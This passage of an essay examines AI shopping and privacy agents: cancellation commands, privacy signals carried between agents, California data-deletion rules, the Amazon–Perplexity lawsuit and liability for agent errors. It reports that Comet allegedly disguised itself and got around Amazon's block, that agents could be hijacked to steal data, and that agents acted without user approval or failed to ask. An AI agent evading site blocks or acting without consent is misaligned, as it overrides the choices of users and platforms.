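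A purchasing protocol without a cancellation command isn't necessarily meant to make cancelling hard. Designers naturally build the purchase first, and a protocol that handles only one-time purchases has no subscription to cancel. A shop can also build its own cancellation tool. But if sellers start offering subscriptions through these protocols without adding a way to cancel, customers will be able to subscribe with one command but will have to go to a website to cancel.

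A cancellation command would need only the few details that a German cancellation page asks for. The shop would reply with the end date and any fee. It could attach a retention offer, as long as the cancellation didn't wait for an answer. The agent would pass the offer on or ignore it, according to the user's instructions.

### Sending a refusal automatically

For one kind of refusal, a working signal already exists. Global Privacy Control (GPC) tells websites not to sell or share a visitor's data:

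1. The user switches it on once, in a browser or a browser extension.
2. The browser adds a short line, "Sec-GPC: 1", to every request it sends to a website. Scripts on the page can read the same choice.
3. The website treats the line as an opt-out, if the law or its own policy requires it to.
4. The website may also publish a small file stating that it honours the signal.

The third step depends on the law. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) say that two earlier signals, P3P and Do Not Track, failed for lack of enforcement. California gives consumers the right to opt out through GPC and will require every browser to include such a setting from 2027. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought cases over GPC. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay California $1.2 million, partly because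 it had ignored the signal. Kochar and colleagues report that compliance is improving slowly.

GPC removes the need to refuse on each site, but it doesn't delete old data, stop a company from using data for its own purposes, or end a subscription.

Agents complicate the second step. A browser sends every request itself, so it can attach the signal to all of them. An agent that books a trip may hand the job to a travel company's agent, which passes the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent. The user probably knows only about the first agent. The agents may communicate through A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, and reach tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Neither protocol has a field for privacy choices.

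Kochar and colleagues therefore put the GPC signal in a general-purpose field that both protocols already have. The first agent attaches it to every message, so that the refusal travels with the data, and software at the receiving end checks for it before storing or reusing anything. They built eight prototypes to test this and related controls. These four show the range:

| Task | Without a privacy preference | With one |
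|---|---|---|
| Plan a trip to Japan | The system saves the trip to the user's profile and logs the request | It saves neither, and the user gets the same itinerary |
| Use a work assistant for six months | An update adds an email tool and a behaviour tracker, both ready to run | Both stay off until the user approves them |
| Book a weekend away | Four of six actions run without the user's approval | The agent asks before anything the user hasn't allowed, and declines if nobody answers |
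| Research a phone on eight websites | The websites and the AI provider all log the requests | Websites that honour the signal stop logging, but the provider's own log hardly changes |

In the weekend booking, the platform had started two of the six actions, fare tracking and a newsletter sign-up, on its own. The preference stopped the platform from treating its own default settings as the user's consent.

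The prototypes show that an agent's messages can carry a refusal, but not that companies will respect it, because the researchers wrote both the signal and the software that obeyed it. The phone research suggests that getting companies to respect refusals may be difficult. It is also hard to check whether they do. Users can inspect an agent that runs on their own computer, but they have to trust the company if the agent runs on its servers.

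Kochar and colleagues read the documentation for 30 AI products from 18 companies. Of the 29 products to which the question applied, only 14 let users opt out of the sale or sharing of their data for advertising. Only 40% of the settings they found had a stated default, so users often can't tell whether they need to change anything.

The scheme also leaves out deletion and subscription settings. It lets an agent pass on a refusal only if the user has already made it. This conflicts with Freiberger's proposed privacy agent, which would make routine cookie choices itself. Passing on a stated refusal is safer, because agents in Liu's tests often failed to ask the user when the user had told them to.

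### Privacy requests through a representative

Since before AI agents could browse the web, California's privacy law has let consumers appoint an "authorised agent", a person or a business, to ask companies to stop selling their data, delete it or hand over a copy. The company may ask for the consumer's signed permission. For deletion or a copy, it may also ask consumers to verify their identity or confirm directly that they gave permission. It may not ask for that extra confirmation for a request only to opt out of sale.

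Honda asked for direct confirmation anyway, which was another part of the case in which the state's privacy agency objected to the extra click in Honda's cookie tool. Direct confirmation defeats much of the purpose of delegating, because someone who appoints a representative to contact 50 companies and then has to answer 50 emails has saved little effort.

An authorised agent has to be a person or a business, so an AI model can't be one by itself. The company that runs the model could be, if it collected the user's signed permission. Software that fills in a form in the user's own browser might count as the user making the request, but the company receiving the request could dispute that, especially if it asks the user to prove who they are.

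California has removed the need to send a separate deletion request to each data broker, a company that sells information about people who are not its customers. A 2023 law, the Delete Act, created a state platform that sends a single request to every registered broker, of which there are more than 500. Californians have been able to use it since January 2026, and brokers had to start processing the requests on 1 August. Contacting 500 brokers separately, at five minutes each, would take about 42 hours.

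The platform also saves people from having to repeat their requests, because brokers must check it at least every 45 days and keep deleting any new data they acquire about the person. This does more than an agent could, because an agent would still have to find 500 different forms and get past whatever checks each broker had added.

The same thing would be harder to build for subscriptions. Brokers all receive one standard instruction, whereas subscriptions have different end dates, minimum terms and fees. A company would also need to be sure which customer was leaving. A state platform could at least forward a standard cancellation notice and record the date the company received it, which would help in any dispute over charges.

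### Whether a platform may exclude a user's agent

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is the main test so far. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. In an October 2025 letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon had blocked the assistant that August, and Kaba alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

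The letter gives several reasons for wanting control:

- **Security.** Researchers had reported that attackers could hijack Comet to steal data, and Amazon can't manage that risk if it can't tell which visitors are agents.
- **Account safety.** Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe.
- **Shopping quality.** The agent might miss the best price or delivery option, and couldn't add a product to a delivery already on its way.

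Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats "bullying" and a danger to user choice, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Several groups backed Perplexity on appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed a brief with Mozilla and others. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued that a broad reading of anti-hacking law would threaten the work of journalists and researchers, who also depend on tools that users voluntarily allow to access their accounts.

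Amazon sued in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. In 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction that, according to *Who's Really at the Keyboard* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), would have temporarily barred the shopping tool from Amazon's site. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls the Ninth Circuit's decision the first ruling on whether such an agent's visits count as unauthorised access.

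The appeals court decided that the customer, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon when the assistant browses. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for using an agent. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). On 10 September the court rejected a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place.

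That doesn't give agents a right of access. The court limited its ruling to the anti-hacking laws and the facts before it, left other claims open, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The facts matter because the court viewed customers as reaching Amazon through their own computers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that a provider that does more of the work itself might become legally responsible.

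Amazon soon tried both remaining routes. On 20 September it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a pop-up telling customers that an unauthorised agent violated its terms. The next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use such details without seeing them.

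So at present an American platform may generally try to keep a user's agent out with technical blocks and contract terms, but in the Ninth Circuit it will struggle to use anti-hacking law against the maker of a tool like Comet. None of these rulings concerns cancellation, and Amazon could block an agent sent to end a Prime membership just as it could block one sent to shop.

The reasons for blocking agents are much weaker for cancellation than for shopping. A hijacked shopping agent might spend hundreds of dollars, whereas a customer whose delivery membership is cancelled can usually reverse the loss by rejoining. Closing an account that holds years of photographs deserves a stronger check. Concerns about the quality of shopping don't apply to someone who wants to leave. Amazon also told reporters that agents bypass its personalised recommendations, but blocking them for that reason protects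 Amazon's influence over what people buy at least as much as it protects the customer.

Bandara and colleagues propose that agents should have the same access as the people they represent. Agents would identify themselves, and websites would limit how fast agents could make requests instead of blocking them. This answers part of Amazon's security argument. But an agent that identifies itself is also easier to stop at the cancellation page, so if agents must identify themselves, websites should have a matching duty. A website that accepts a login for other account changes should let an identified agent refuse, opt out and cancel.

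### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Suppose an agent presses "Start free trial" to close a pop-up, and a month later the user is charged $15. In nearly every American state, the user is bound by default, because under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act software can form a contract for someone who never looked at what it did. The act lets people undo some errors, but that rule was written for a person who mistypes something in a company's system and gets no chance to correct it, so it fits badly when the user's own software makes the mistake.

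The user's best argument against the seller is that the seller never obtained the informed consent required by ROSCA, the federal law on online subscriptions. The statute doesn't specify whose understanding counts when software clicks for the user. A seller that disguised the trial as a way to close the pop-up would have a weak defence either way, since the same design could mislead a person.

A United Nations model law on automated contracting, adopted in 2024, deals with the problem more directly. It would stop a seller from relying on an automated action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the seller knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. The rule would cover a shop that sets traps for agents. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

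Claims against the agent's provider are harder. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, note that one company may supply the model, another the software around it and a third the tools it uses. The person supervising may see only the final result, while the decisive step happened earlier and another company holds the log. They also note that the EU's revised product liability law treats software as a product. But that law compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, so an unwanted subscription charge alone would not qualify.

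A fair rule would put the loss on whoever could most easily have prevented it:

| What happened | Who should pay |
|---|---|
| The page hid the price or disguised the trial | The seller |
| The page was clear, but the agent ignored an instruction to refuse offers | The agent's provider |
| The page was clear, and the user had told the agent to accept whatever it needed to | The user |

In practice the user pays first, because the charge is on their card, and few people will sue over $15. The quickest remedy is usually a refund from the seller. Under OpenAI's protocol, the user can still ask the shop for one, since the shop takes the payment in its own name and remains responsible for refunds. If the free trial hasn't used up the 14-day right to withdraw, a European customer can also withdraw without having to argue about who made the mistake.

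If the seller refuses, the user can dispute the charge with the card issuer, which may reply that anyone who gives an agent a card has authorised its purchases. The user's best answer would be a saved instruction to refuse all offers, together with a record of the page the agent saw. Providers could avoid many of these disputes by promising to refund subscriptions that their agents start against the user's instructions, which would also give providers a financial reason to prevent the mistake.
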